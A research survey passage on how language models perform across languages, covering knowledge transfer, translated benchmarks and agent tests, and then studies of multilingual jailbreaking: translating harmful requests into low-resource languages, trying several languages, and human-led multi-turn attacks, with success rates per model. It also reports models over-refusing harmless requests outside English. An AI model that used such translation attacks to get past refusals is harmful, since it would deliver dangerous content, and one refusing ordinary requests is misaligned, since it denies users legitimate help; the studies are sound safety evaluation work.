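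A model may store a fact and still fail to produce it. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports accuracy on ECLeKTic of 38.4 percent when the model worked in the language of the question, and 50.6 percent when it tried to recall the answer through 13 languages. For questions in Korean, accuracy rose from 29.9 to 45.1 percent. It also rose for English questions, from 44.5 to 53.9 percent, so some of the benefit probably comes from having more attempts. But the model must already have stored many of the facts it had failed to produce, because it had no other source for them.

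*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tests knowledge transfer more directly, with a controlled training experiment. The researchers made sure that the subjects of their questions never appeared in the model's Persian training text, so it could learn about them only from English. The model's transfer score in Persian was 39.9 percent, against an estimated floor of 26.0 percent. Some knowledge carried over, but most of it was not accessible in Persian.

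Bajpai and colleagues consider this kind of recall less important in practice, because a model can usually search the web. That is fair for simple questions, but a search can fail for the same reason if the only relevant page uses a different script and spelling.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

A multiple-choice exam requires a model to read a language but not to write it, and someone who wants a letter in Hausa needs a model that can do both. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared test scores with user ratings from LMArena, a site where people rate models' answers, for three open models, each with and without written-out reasoning. Scores on a multilingual maths test had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.09) but correlated strongly with scores on a similar English test (0.94). Scores on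 a multiple-choice test of regional knowledge had a slightly negative correlation with the ratings (−0.26).

Correlations from six data points are unreliable, but the errors suggest the same thing. On the maths test, all of one Qwen model's mistakes in French, Russian and Thai were in reasoning, not in comprehension of the questions. A better score on such a test may therefore come entirely from better mathematics.

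Their alternative, a test called Lost in Translation, has a model translate an English text through four other languages and back into English. A judge model then compares the result with the original, so it needs to read only English, and nobody has to write a reference translation. The test sends 200 texts through each of eight chains of languages. The judge deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a text passes if it scores at least 80.

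Gemini-3-Flash passed 97.0 percent of texts on the high-resource chains, which use languages such as Japanese, German and Turkish, but 59.2 percent on the two low-resource chains. One of those runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the other through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The next best model on the low-resource chains, Gemma-4-31B, passed 32.0 percent. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B fell from 80.0 percent on the high-resource chains to 1.2 percent on the low-resource ones.

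These figures understate the quality of a single translation, because each text goes through five translations and errors accumulate. If the five succeeded independently and equally often, a pass rate of 59 percent would mean that each succeeded about 90 percent of the time. But a round trip can also hide faults, because an awkward or impolite sentence in Guarani may come back as good English.

Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPSEA*, tested writing along with other skills in 12 languages of Southeast Asia. Professional translators produced the material that didn't already exist in these languages. The researchers class Vietnamese, Filipino, Indonesian and Thai as high-resource and the other eight, including Malay, Burmese and Lao, as low-resource. The table gives accuracy on maths problems and a word-overlap score for answers copied from a passage:

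| Model | Maths, English | Maths, low-resource | Passage, English | Passage, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.0 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2 | 36.2 | 71.9 | 37.9 |

The three models' maths scores are within six points of each other in English but 60 points apart in the low-resource languages. An English score is therefore a poor guide to how a small model will do in Khmer or Ilocano.

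Some errors come from a better-known neighbouring language. "Lawas" means "week" in Ilocano and "body" in Cebuano, and several models turned an Ilocano maths problem about weeks into one about health. Some errors in the passage scores are less serious. Burmese and Khmer have their own numerals, and models often wrote the answer in Western digits, which doesn't count as an exact copy.

### Tasks that take many steps

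Agents, which use software tools to carry out a task in several steps, lose more of their ability outside English than the exam scores suggest. In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated an English test for agents into ten languages. The agent uses a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. A typical task is to find certain messages and then reschedule a meeting. A program compares the agent's actions with the correct ones.

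All seven agents did worse outside English. Each agent had three tries at each task and passed if at least one succeeded. On this measure, the average loss ranged from 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 points for a small Qwen model. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest scores, 82.7 percent in English and 73.6 percent on average in the other languages.

Opus 4.7 loses 14.0 points in other languages with a single try, 9.1 points if one success in three tries is enough, and 17.5 points if all three must succeed. It can complete most of the tasks in those languages, but less reliably than in English. Since a user normally asks only once, the 9.1-point figure understates the practical difference. Extra tries didn't help most of the other agents much, because they failed the same tasks each time.

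In the three agents whose failures the researchers examined, errors with numbers or categories were about as common as in English. Almost all the additional failures came from taking the wrong number of actions or writing an unsatisfactory reply. The agents also used more of their actions to look things up and fewer to make changes.

Larger models didn't close the gap between English and other languages. Among four sizes of Qwen 3.5, the gap was 8.1 points for the model with the lowest average score and 12.7 points for the one with the highest. As the HAT example showed, a wider gap doesn't mean that transfer got worse. The reported averages imply that the lowest-scoring model did about 55 percent as well in other languages as in English and the highest-scoring one about 60 percent, so the proportional loss hardly changed.

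### Grammar in the least-resourced languages

All these tests combine language with some other skill. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) isolates grammar as far as possible by using pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, like "The cooks stir the soup" and "The cooks stirs the soup". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. The model doesn't have to follow an instruction or know any facts.

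The study sorts 101 languages by the amount of text in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. For the seven languages with more than 100 billion tokens, the largest model in each of six open families scored between 92 and 99 percent. For the 36 languages with 10 million tokens or fewer, the same models scored about 60 to 69 percent. These 36 include both languages with no living speakers, such as Gothic, and languages that are still spoken, such as Abkhaz.

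The training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant made the results worse. In the lowest group, the average fell from 65.3 to 62.5 percent, a loss of almost a fifth of the margin above guessing. In the highest group, it fell from 97.9 to 94.5 percent, a loss of about 7 percent of the margin. Chen and Jumelet note that this later training uses mostly high-resource languages. They also found that a short introductory phrase in the language itself improved the scores, so a test without one may underestimate what a model knows.

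### Shared concepts and reasoning in English

*When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes three stages in how models process other languages. The early layers convert the input into concepts that many languages share, the middle layers work with those concepts, and the late layers convert the result into the output language. If this account is right, a model can learn long division mainly from English text and use it for a question in Swahili, because only the first and last stages need to handle Swahili well. This would explain why maths carries over better than facts or grammar.

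Researchers have found some concepts that a model uses across languages. Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages and examined its activations. The same internal features for smallness and for opposites were active each time. They activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Larger models shared more of their features between languages.

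Seeing the same activations in two languages doesn't prove that the model uses them. Patching experiments, which *When Meanings Meet* also discusses, are stronger evidence. Researchers copy the activations for a concept from a run in one language into a run in another. If the second run then produces that concept in the second language, the copied activations must have carried the meaning.

Researchers disagree about whether the middle stage is neutral or essentially English. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), high-resource languages produced activations closer to those for English than other languages did. This could mean that the model converts its input into English, or that the concepts are shared but lean towards English because English dominated the training text.

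Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, dispute that the middle layers are neutral between languages. If those layers held only meaning, a sentence and its translation would have similar representations there. They gave the same sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French to a small Llama model with 16 layers. In the first, eighth and last layers, at least 98 percent of the sentences had representations closest to the average for their own language.

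This result doesn't rule out shared concepts. Each activation in that model is a list of 2,048 numbers, which is enough to encode both a sentence's meaning and its language. The model also has only 1 billion parameters, and Anthropic found less sharing in smaller models. But the result is evidence against a strict version of the three-stage account, in which information about the language disappears in the middle and comes back at the end.

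The reasoning that models write out before answering is easier to observe. Bandarkar and colleagues found that their five models almost always reasoned in English, although some occasionally used Chinese for Chinese questions. Reasoning in English seems to help. When Han and colleagues told models which language to reason in, the models did at least as well in English as in the language of the question, and the benefit was larger for low-resource languages. The choice made almost no difference to Gemini-2.5-Pro's performance in maths.

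Working in English also makes a model's reasoning longer. Bajpai and colleagues found that Gemini models wrote about 5 percent more reasoning for maths questions in other languages, and 15 to 20 percent more on most other tests. Users pay for this extra reasoning as well as the extra tokens that many languages need.

Reasoning in English should also make facts easier to recall, so Bandarkar and colleagues are surprised that the script barrier remains. Their explanation is that a name in another script shares few or no tokens with the name the model learned. The model then has to connect the two by meaning alone, which is difficult for a name it has rarely seen.

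### Errors in the translated tests

Most of these comparisons rely on translated questions, and a bad translation can make a model look worse than it is. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports many translation errors in MGSM, the widely used set of maths problems that MGSMv2 corrects. In one problem, every second glass costs 60 percent of the full price, but in the German version every additional glass costs 60 percent. A model that solved the German problem correctly was therefore marked wrong.

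The program that marked the answers also made mistakes. It was set up for English number formats, so it misread "2.000", the usual form of two thousand in many French answers, and it failed to recognise Bengali numerals. Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the marking but left the models unchanged. GPT-5's score rose from 97.6 to 99.6 percent in English and from 80.0 to 98.4 percent in French, which cut the gap from 17.6 points to 1.2. Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali rose from 45.2 to 91.2 percent, mostly because the numerals were now recognised.

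The problem extends beyond maths. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined machine translations of five English tests into European languages. In Danish, one question about stopping distance had become a question about stopping time. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on questions with translation errors, even after the researchers allowed for faults in the English originals. The errors hardly changed the ranking of the models, so a badly translated test can still show which of two models is better in Danish. However, it exaggerates how much both lose compared with English.

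This objection is right for strong models on school maths, because they show almost no gap on the corrected test. Weaker models still do. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, scores 99.6 percent in English and 81.2 percent in Swahili on that test. Peter and colleagues add that MGSM is now so easy for the best models that it could hardly reveal any remaining gap.

Translation errors explain less of the other results. People checked ECLeKTic's translations, and it still shows a gap between scripts, although uncertain spelling of names may account for part of it. The round-trip test uses no translated questions. Translated tests can also overstate a model's ability. Han and colleagues warn that their questions may favour models that have learned a language largely from translated text.

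Caciolai and colleagues analyzed the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 and estimated that 55 percent of the gap in their agent test comes from the model, 35 percent from faulty translation and 10 percent from the checking program. In one task, the agent had to find calendar events whose titles began with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles, and all three attempts failed in each of those languages. Five people reviewed a sample of 140 failures and agreed with the automatic attribution in 91 percent of cases. If these shares apply to the model's single-try gap of 14.0 points, about 8 points come from the model itself.

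## Do models refuse harmful requests equally in every language?

Models still do not refuse harmful requests equally in every language. In 2023, translating a harmful request into a language with little training text was often enough to make GPT-4 answer it. A single translated request now fails against many models, and some models refuse more often in other languages than in English. Estimates of the gap between languages vary widely, partly because the tests measure different things.

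### Translated requests in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful English instructions into 12 languages and sent every version to GPT-4. They translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand. The table gives the percentage of requests that GPT-4 answered, refused, or met with something that was neither, such as nonsense:

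| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Italian | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |

Later papers often repeat the comparison of 79 percent for low-resource languages with less than 1 percent for English. The 79 percent counts a request if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of the last four languages in the table, so the low-resource group gets four tries at each request and English gets only one. The figure still describes a real risk, because an attacker can try several languages. By the same count, four mid-resource languages reached 22 percent and four high-resource languages 11 percent. If the four low-resource tries had been independent, the rates in the table would have produced 84 percent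 rather than 79.

GPT-4 refused fewer than one in twenty of the Hmong requests but answered only 29 percent. In many of the other cases, it named the language or translated the request into English. It also misread some requests, for example taking a computer script for the script of a play. Its poor Hmong prevented far more harmful answers than its refusals did. The harmful answers it did give were less detailed than those a well-known English jailbreak produced.

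Deng and colleagues built MultiJail at about the same time. It contains 315 requests in English and nine other languages, and researchers still use it. Deng's team considered both attackers who choose a language deliberately and people who ask in their own. For the second group, requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as those in high-resource ones, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced a second test set, XSafety, on which all four models tested were much less safe outside English.

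### Models that are least safe in English

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) used MultiJail to test 16 newer models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most of the models at four settings that control how random the replies are, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each of the ten languages, and GPT-5.2 judged the resulting 1.9 million replies. Some of the models are small, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the developers have since released newer generations.

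The share of harmful replies ranged from 2.3 percent for one Claude configuration to 28.1 percent for one Grok configuration. Every Claude configuration stayed below 5 percent and every GPT configuration below 7 percent. Settings that made replies more random consistently produced more harmful ones.

GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the 2023 results would suggest. Grok did worst in English, where 22.0 percent of its replies were harmful, and best in Bengali, at 12.3 percent. For Grok configurations without written-out reasoning, the figures were 35.4 and 18.8 percent. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3 percent, so its weaker safety in English matters less in practice.

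Those 22 configurations represent only a handful of models, because most models appear four times. When the team repeated the test on XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. The reversal therefore occurs with both sets of requests, although which models show it depends partly on the set.

Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of requests and replies from the reversed configurations. The English reply typically complied in detail, while the reply in the low-resource language was a short refusal. They have no explanation of the mechanism but suggest, among other possibilities, that developers aim for different balances between helpfulness and caution.

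### Separating the causes of a harmful answer

A raw rate of harmful replies can't distinguish a careless model from a difficult language or a badly translated request. Zhang and colleagues separate these causes with item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students, the requests are the questions, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer:

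P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 as *x* grows. The other symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely.
- δ is an adjustment for that model in that language. A negative value means that the model is less safe there.
- β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
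- γ is how much harder the language makes every request, for every model.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this particular language.
- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition.

If a model has θ = 2, a request has α = 1 and all other parameters are zero, the probability of a safe reply is σ(2), or 0.88. If the request is unusually difficult in Thai, with τ = 1.5, the probability falls to σ(0.5), or 0.62, so the chance of a harmful reply rises from 12 to 38 percent. With α = 2, the same change would lower the probability of a safe reply from 0.98 to 0.73.

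Setting γ to 1.5 instead of τ would also give 0.62, so we can't tell from one request which of the two is the cause. The cause is γ if every model does worse on every Thai request, τ if every model does worse on this request alone, and δ if only one model does worse across all Thai requests. For an average request, a model is safer in Thai than in English when its δ is larger than the language's γ.

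The data alone don't determine γ and τ, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in that language changes no prediction. To settle the values, the team chose as anchors the 40 requests whose results varied least across languages and held their τ close to zero. It also used a statistical assumption that shrinks the other τ values towards zero unless the evidence for them is strong. The separation between γ and τ depends on the anchors, because if they all became harder in Swahili, the calculation would attribute that to the language as a whole.

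The calculation confirms that Grok's problem in English is a real weakness. Its configurations without reasoning have the lowest θ, averaging −0.36 against 0.92 for all configurations, and their δ is mostly positive outside English. Low-resource languages also make particular requests harder. In Javanese, 44 percent of the requests outside the anchor set were harder than in English after allowing for the language's general effect, compared with 34 percent in Swahili and between 17 and 27 percent in the other seven languages. The largest τ values were mostly in requests about theft, property crime and weapons, while requests about discrimination had lower values.

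Including τ improves prediction. On results left out of the fitting, the full formula ranked a safe result above an unsafe one 94 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent without τ. For a language left out of the fitting entirely, the figure was 87.5 percent. For a model family left out entirely, though, the formula did slightly worse than a simple table of past rates for each request and language.

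Models were also more likely in low-resource languages to refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next, which helps an attacker who repeats the request.

### Seventy-eight low-resource languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports a much larger gap across ten widely used models, tested in English and 78 low-resource languages. When given translations of requests it had handled safely in English, the best model replied unsafely 21.9 percent of the time and the worst 44.4 percent. Migone heads research at Welo Data, which supplies data for training and testing AI models and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Welo Data (2025) announced what appears to be the same study in November 2025, so the models probably date from that year or earlier.

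Migone's figure, the bypass rate, is a different quantity from the one the Stanford team reports. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and in Zulu, with these results:

| | Harmful in Zulu | Safe in Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in English | 8 | 2 |
| Safe in English | 27 | 63 |

The share of harmful replies is 10 percent in English and 35 percent in Zulu. The bypass rate is 27 out of 90, or 30 percent, because it leaves out the ten requests that already got harmful replies in English. It measures how often an attacker whose English request was refused gets a harmful reply by translating it.

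Because of the same choice, the bypass rate can't show that a model is safer outside English. It counts replies that change from safe to harmful but not those that change from harmful to safe. If a model failed at random on 10 percent of requests in both languages, its bypass rate would be 10 percent even though language made no difference. Grok's average failure rates in English and Bengali would produce a bypass rate of about 12 percent if the failures in the two languages were unrelated, although Bengali was the safer language.

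The metric explains why only one study can report a reversal, but it doesn't fully explain why Migone's figures are so high. The choice of languages probably contributes. MultiJail includes Chinese, Italian and Korean, while apart from English, Migone tested only low-resource languages. Welo Data (2026) reports that safety fell most in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan language families of Africa. MultiJail's only language from either family is Swahili.

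Translation quality may contribute too. Migone found that some language families were riskier than others for most models, but it is hard to tell how much of this pattern came from failed translations. Models also differed in which families were risky, and those differences remained under every statistical control. Studies also test different models, and the ranking of models is unstable. Migone used the same replies to estimate the bypass rate in three ways, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method. The study therefore supports the claim that translation often weakens refusals more strongly than it supports any judgment about which model to trust.

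The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, warns in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can be less effective outside English, particularly in low-resource languages and prompts that mix languages.

### Conversations in four African languages

Poor translation can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) of Stellenbosch University in South Africa tested seven models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa. They class these languages as low-resource because each makes up less than 0.1 percent of Common Crawl. The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

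Single translated requests usually did not get harmful replies. On 47 requests from MultiJail, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10 percent of the time, at 13.0 percent in Swahili and 17.4 percent in Zulu. Every model gave harmful replies least often in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant.

The researchers then used 55 conversations in which the harmful aim emerges over several turns. They first sent the original English turns and machine translations of them. Afterwards, native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's replies. The table gives the percentage of conversations that produced harmful content:

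| Language | Fixed turns | Human-led | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3 | 63.3 | +1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1 | 61.7 | +12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 | +12.3 |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that bad translation, more than stronger safeguards, kept the Zulu and Xhosa rates low. That is plausible, since the machine-translated conversations in those languages also produced more gibberish and irrelevant replies. But the human testers also raised the English rate by 15 points without any translation, so some of the rise in Zulu and Xhosa must come from testers adapting to the replies. The human testers used only three of the seven models, which did not include Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant, so the two columns may not average over the same models.

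The testers' skill also made a large difference. One Zulu speaker succeeded in 29 percent of conversations and another in 79 percent. Swahili had only one tester, so its small change is weak evidence. English also had an advantage because the original collection contained only conversations that had already worked as jailbreaks.

### Korean requests about Korean places

A request about an American institution keeps its American setting when translated into Korean, so *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varied language and setting separately. The team, from the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, used 1,235 harmful tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information. Most used jailbreak tactics such as role play. For the 670 tasks that referred to particular places or institutions, the team made four versions, pairing each language with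 an American and a Korean setting. Native speakers translated the tasks and replaced, for example, an American test site with a Korean one. The other 565 tasks had no local references and needed only an English and a Korean version.

The score measures how harmful a reply is. Each task has up to seven yes-or-no questions about dangerous content, each weighted from 1 to 3. A refusal scores zero. Any other reply scores the total weight of the questions answered yes, divided by the total weight of all the questions. If the weights are 1, 2 and 3 and only the first two questions are answered yes, the reply scores (1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 3), or 50 on a scale of 100.

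On the tasks without local references, 12 of the 14 models had lower harm scores in Korean than in English. The average drop was about 10 points. On the other tasks, changing the setting from American to Korean lowered scores by about another 4 points. Refusals explain only part of the drop, since most models' answers also contained less harmful content in Korean.

Lee and colleagues suspected that the jailbreaks were tuned too closely to English, because testers had refined them against American models. They therefore removed the tactics and left short, direct requests. Models complied with only 9.6 percent of these on average. The average rates in English and Korean were nearly equal, but only because opposite gaps in two groups of models nearly cancelled out. The closed models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, still complied less in Korean, by 4.5 percentage points, while the five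 general-purpose open models complied more, by 6.0 points.

The English jailbreaks had therefore hidden those open models' weakness in Korean. The closed models seem more cautious in Korean, whatever the form of the request. Neither finding contradicts the results for low-resource languages, because Korean has far more text than Zulu or Hmong. Lee and colleagues also note that in CAGE, an earlier Korean benchmark, culturally adapted prompts were more successful than direct translations. CAGE covers a broader range of harms and uses prompts written by a language model.

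### More refusals of harmless requests

Extra caution in Korean also makes models less useful to ordinary users. Each task in ROK-FORTRESS has a harmless counterpart with similar keywords. Models refused these more often in Korean too, in some cases about twice as often as in English, so part of their apparent safety is over-refusal.

Outside English, one model may refuse fewer harmful requests while another refuses more harmless ones, and a combined safety score would hide this difference. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in English and 11 other languages, using unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Llama refused 97.5 percent of the unsafe requests in English, 80.6 percent in Bengali and 69.5 percent in Turkish. Qwen refused unsafe requests at nearly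 the same rate in every language, but it refused 6.4 percent of the harmless ones in English and between 13.0 and 23.7 percent in the other languages.

Neuwinger and colleagues found a similar trade-off in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. In every language, it gave almost no harmful answers but refused many harmless requests. Other open models were much less consistent across languages. OLMo 32B gave harmful answers to 1.1 percent of harmful prompts in Chinese and 26.8 percent in Belarusian.

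### Whether the model understood the request

Models sometimes appear safe in languages they handle badly because they don't understand the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models on 400 requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Most models refused less and gave more harmful answers in the two African languages. Many of the safe responses in Yoruba were safe because the model failed to engage with the request at all. In Pidgin, requests for cultural stereotypes were the most likely to get past the models' safeguards.

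However, misunderstood prompts don't explain Grok's results. Zhang and colleagues used another model to sort Grok's safe replies into real refusals and signs of confusion. Only 2.2 percent showed confusion, and correcting for them changed the harmful-answer rates by less than one percentage point. Grok still gave harmful answers 6 to 9 points more often in English than in each of the low-resource languages. Those languages were ones such as Swahili and Javanese, so the check doesn't rule out confusion in languages that Grok handles less well than these.

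### Whether the translation was faulty

One mistranslation in MultiJail turned a request about starting a car without its key into a harmless one about warming the car up. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, and the raters found noticeable problems in 11 percent. Deng and colleagues, though, had presented the translations as the work of native speakers.

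These errors explain some extreme cases, but translation quality accounts for only about 1 percent of the overall variation in τ. Badly translated requests had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for well-translated ones. At those averages, the model with θ = 2 in the earlier example would reply safely to 81 percent of badly translated requests and 87 percent of well-translated ones.

Better translation goes with slightly safer replies in the Stanford data, but Marx and Dunaiski found the reverse. The form of the attack may explain the difference. When a single request is badly translated, it can lose the words that would have triggered a refusal. An attack spread over a long conversation only works if the model can follow the attacker's aim across turns, and bad translation makes that harder.

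Even an accurate translation can change how threatening a request seems. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated requests with extreme τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to American institutions or slurs that mean little elsewhere, and others sounded less threatening or more formal in the new language. Thirty examples are too few to show how common this is. Some of the English originals are also poor tests of refusal, because a model can answer them without doing anything wrong. An AI judge rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one from someone who wanted to protect a credit card from criminals.

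### Whether the judge got it right

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's judgments with those of two human evaluators on 300 replies and found 93 to 97 percent agreement. Native speakers checked the Chinese, Thai and Bengali replies, and the evaluators used machine translation for the other languages. Two more AI judges gave broadly similar scores. The agreement is good, but many of the rates in the study are below 5 percent, so even a few errors matter. Suppose 4 percent of replies are harmful in both English and Javanese, and a judge catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies in English and 5 percent in Javanese, the measured rates will be 5.0 and 8.8 percent. An error of that size could not produce Grok's gap between English and Bengali, but it could produce many of the smaller gaps.

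Lee and colleagues found that a panel of AI judges that works well in English may work less well in Korean. They compared the verdicts of 2,024 three-judge panels with human labels, using a score that reaches 1 when a panel flags every harmful item and no harmless ones. The best panel for the original English tasks scored 0.88 on them but 0.75 on the Korean tasks with a Korean setting. The team chose another panel that scored lower in English but varied less between versions of the tasks.

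The scoring method can determine whether translating a harmful request appears to get past a model's refusals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applied three scorers to the same low-resource-language attacks on three models, and the measured success rates were 96.0, 62.7 and 2.7 percent. Of the 50 final replies from Vicuna, an old open model and one of the three tested, 31 merely translated the request back into English. A scorer that looks for common refusal phrases counts these replies as successful attacks.

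Two studies of the same model in Yoruba differ almost as much. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9 percent of 572 harmful requests. Gaikwad found unsafe replies to 7 of 75 requests, or 9.3 percent. The first study translated the replies into English before a guard model classified them for compliance, while Gaikwad used a guard model to check the Yoruba replies directly for unsafe content. The studies also used different requests, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from how the replies were judged.

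Gaikwad's pooled rate for five languages other than English was also 9.3 percent, compared with zero in English. Gaikwad sees the drop from 79 percent in 2023 as consistent with two more years of safety training. But Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, only a year later, and the 79 percent came from a different model and a different set of requests, with a count that allowed four languages per request. Gaikwad is more cautious about the Yoruba figure, which rests mostly on six replies that no Yoruba speaker has checked.

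## Why a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili, but would refuse it in English, may have failed to distinguish the Swahili request from a harmless one. Or its activations may have marked the request as harmful, but too weakly to produce a refusal. The reply alone doesn't show which happened. To fix the first problem, the model has to learn more of the language, while the second may need only an adjustment.

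Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that many of these failures happen after the model has recognised the harm. They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B), so their results may not hold for the much larger commercial models. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl: ten high-resource languages with more than 1 percent each, seven medium-resource languages with 0.1 to 1 percent, and six low-resource languages with less than 0.1 percent (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

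Each model received 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in every language. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that it refused:

| Languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 85.6 | 83.5 | 94.5 | 87.9 |
| Medium-resource | 74.4 | 69.8 | 92.5 | 78.9 |
| Low-resource | 28.8 | 32.5 | 70.3 | 43.9 |

Refusals of harmless prompts rose instead, from about 1 percent in the high-resource languages to about 10 percent in the low-resource ones. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5 percent of the harmful prompts and 39.8 percent of the harmless ones, so whether a prompt was harmful had little effect on whether Qwen refused it. The judge model counted garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so the 56 percent of harmful prompts that were not refused in low-resource languages did not all get harmful replies.

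### The harmfulness direction

An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful and harmless prompts produce points in different regions, the line from one region to the other gives a direction that corresponds to harm. Aziz and colleagues take the activation at the last token of each prompt, in a middle layer where this direction strongly affects refusal. They average the activations of harmful prompts (*μ*_H) and of harmless prompts (*μ*_N) from the ten high-resource languages, subtract, and scale the result to length 1:

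*v* = (*μ*_H − *μ*_N) / |*μ*_H − *μ*_N|.

The harmfulness score of a prompt with activation *h* is *s* = *h* · *v*, which measures how far *h* lies along the direction *v*.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and harmful prompts averaged (4, 7) and harmless ones (1, 3). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8, and the average harmless one scores 3.

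Now take three prompts of each type in English and in a low-resource language, with these scores:

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Low-resource language | 4, 5, 7 | 1, 2, 3 |

If the model refuses whenever the score is above 6, it refuses all three harmful prompts in English but only one in the other language. Yet every harmful prompt in that language scores higher than every harmless one, so a threshold of 3.5 would separate them. In English, that threshold would also block the harmless prompt that scores 4, so no single threshold works for both languages. A real network contains no such explicit rule, but the example shows how a model can have the information needed to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and still not refuse.

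The three models showed this pattern. Aziz and colleagues measured separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 1 for both rows of the table, and 0.5 would mean the score was no better than chance. In most languages it was above 0.85. Even the lowest values in low-resource languages were far above 0.5, including in some languages where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful prompts. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores on average in all three models.

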